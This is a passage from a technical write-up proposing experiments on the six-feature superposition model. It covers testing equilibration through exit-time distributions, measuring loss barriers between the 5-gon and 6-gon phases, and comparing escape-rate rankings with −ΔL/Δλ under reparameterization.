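The six-feature model of superposition is a good place to test the assumptions about equilibration, barriers and escape rates, because its critical points are known exactly.

To test for equilibration, one could start a thousand runs at different points of the 5-gon's region and record when each one leaves. If a run's behavior no longer depends on its starting point, the chance of leaving per unit of time is constant and the exit times follow an exponential distribution. Exit times from a saddle are much less spread out. In the earlier ensemble of two-weight networks, the median time was about 7.6 and the middle half of the runs fell between 7.1 and 8.4. An exponential distribution with the same median would put the middle half between about 3.2 and 15.3.

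The 5-gon may well fail this test. Its sixth bias can vary without changing the loss, so Langevin noise moves it only by diffusion. At temperature 1/600, spreading over a distance of 1 takes about 300 units of time, more than a quarter of those training runs. Plain SGD doesn't move that bias while the sixth output is off for every input, because both the gradient and the batch noise are then zero. Running both Langevin dynamics and SGD would show whether a failure comes from the landscape or the noise.

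To measure the barrier between two polygons, one can lay a chain of weight settings between them and adjust it until the highest loss along it can't go any lower. The path from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is the one to measure first. A barrier well above 0.012 would explain why no run made this transition. If the barrier is much lower, that would suggest the cause is the shape of the noise or a passage too narrow for the runs to find.

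Measuring escape rates takes many runs from a phase with several exits. One would count the first exits to each neighbouring phase at several temperatures, then compare the ranking of the phases by exit count with their ranking by −ΔL/Δλ. One should also repeat the experiment with some weights rescaled and the prior adjusted to match, which changes the escape rates but not the ratios −ΔL/Δλ. If a modest rescaling reverses the ranking by exit count, any agreement in the original coordinates depended on the network's parameterization.
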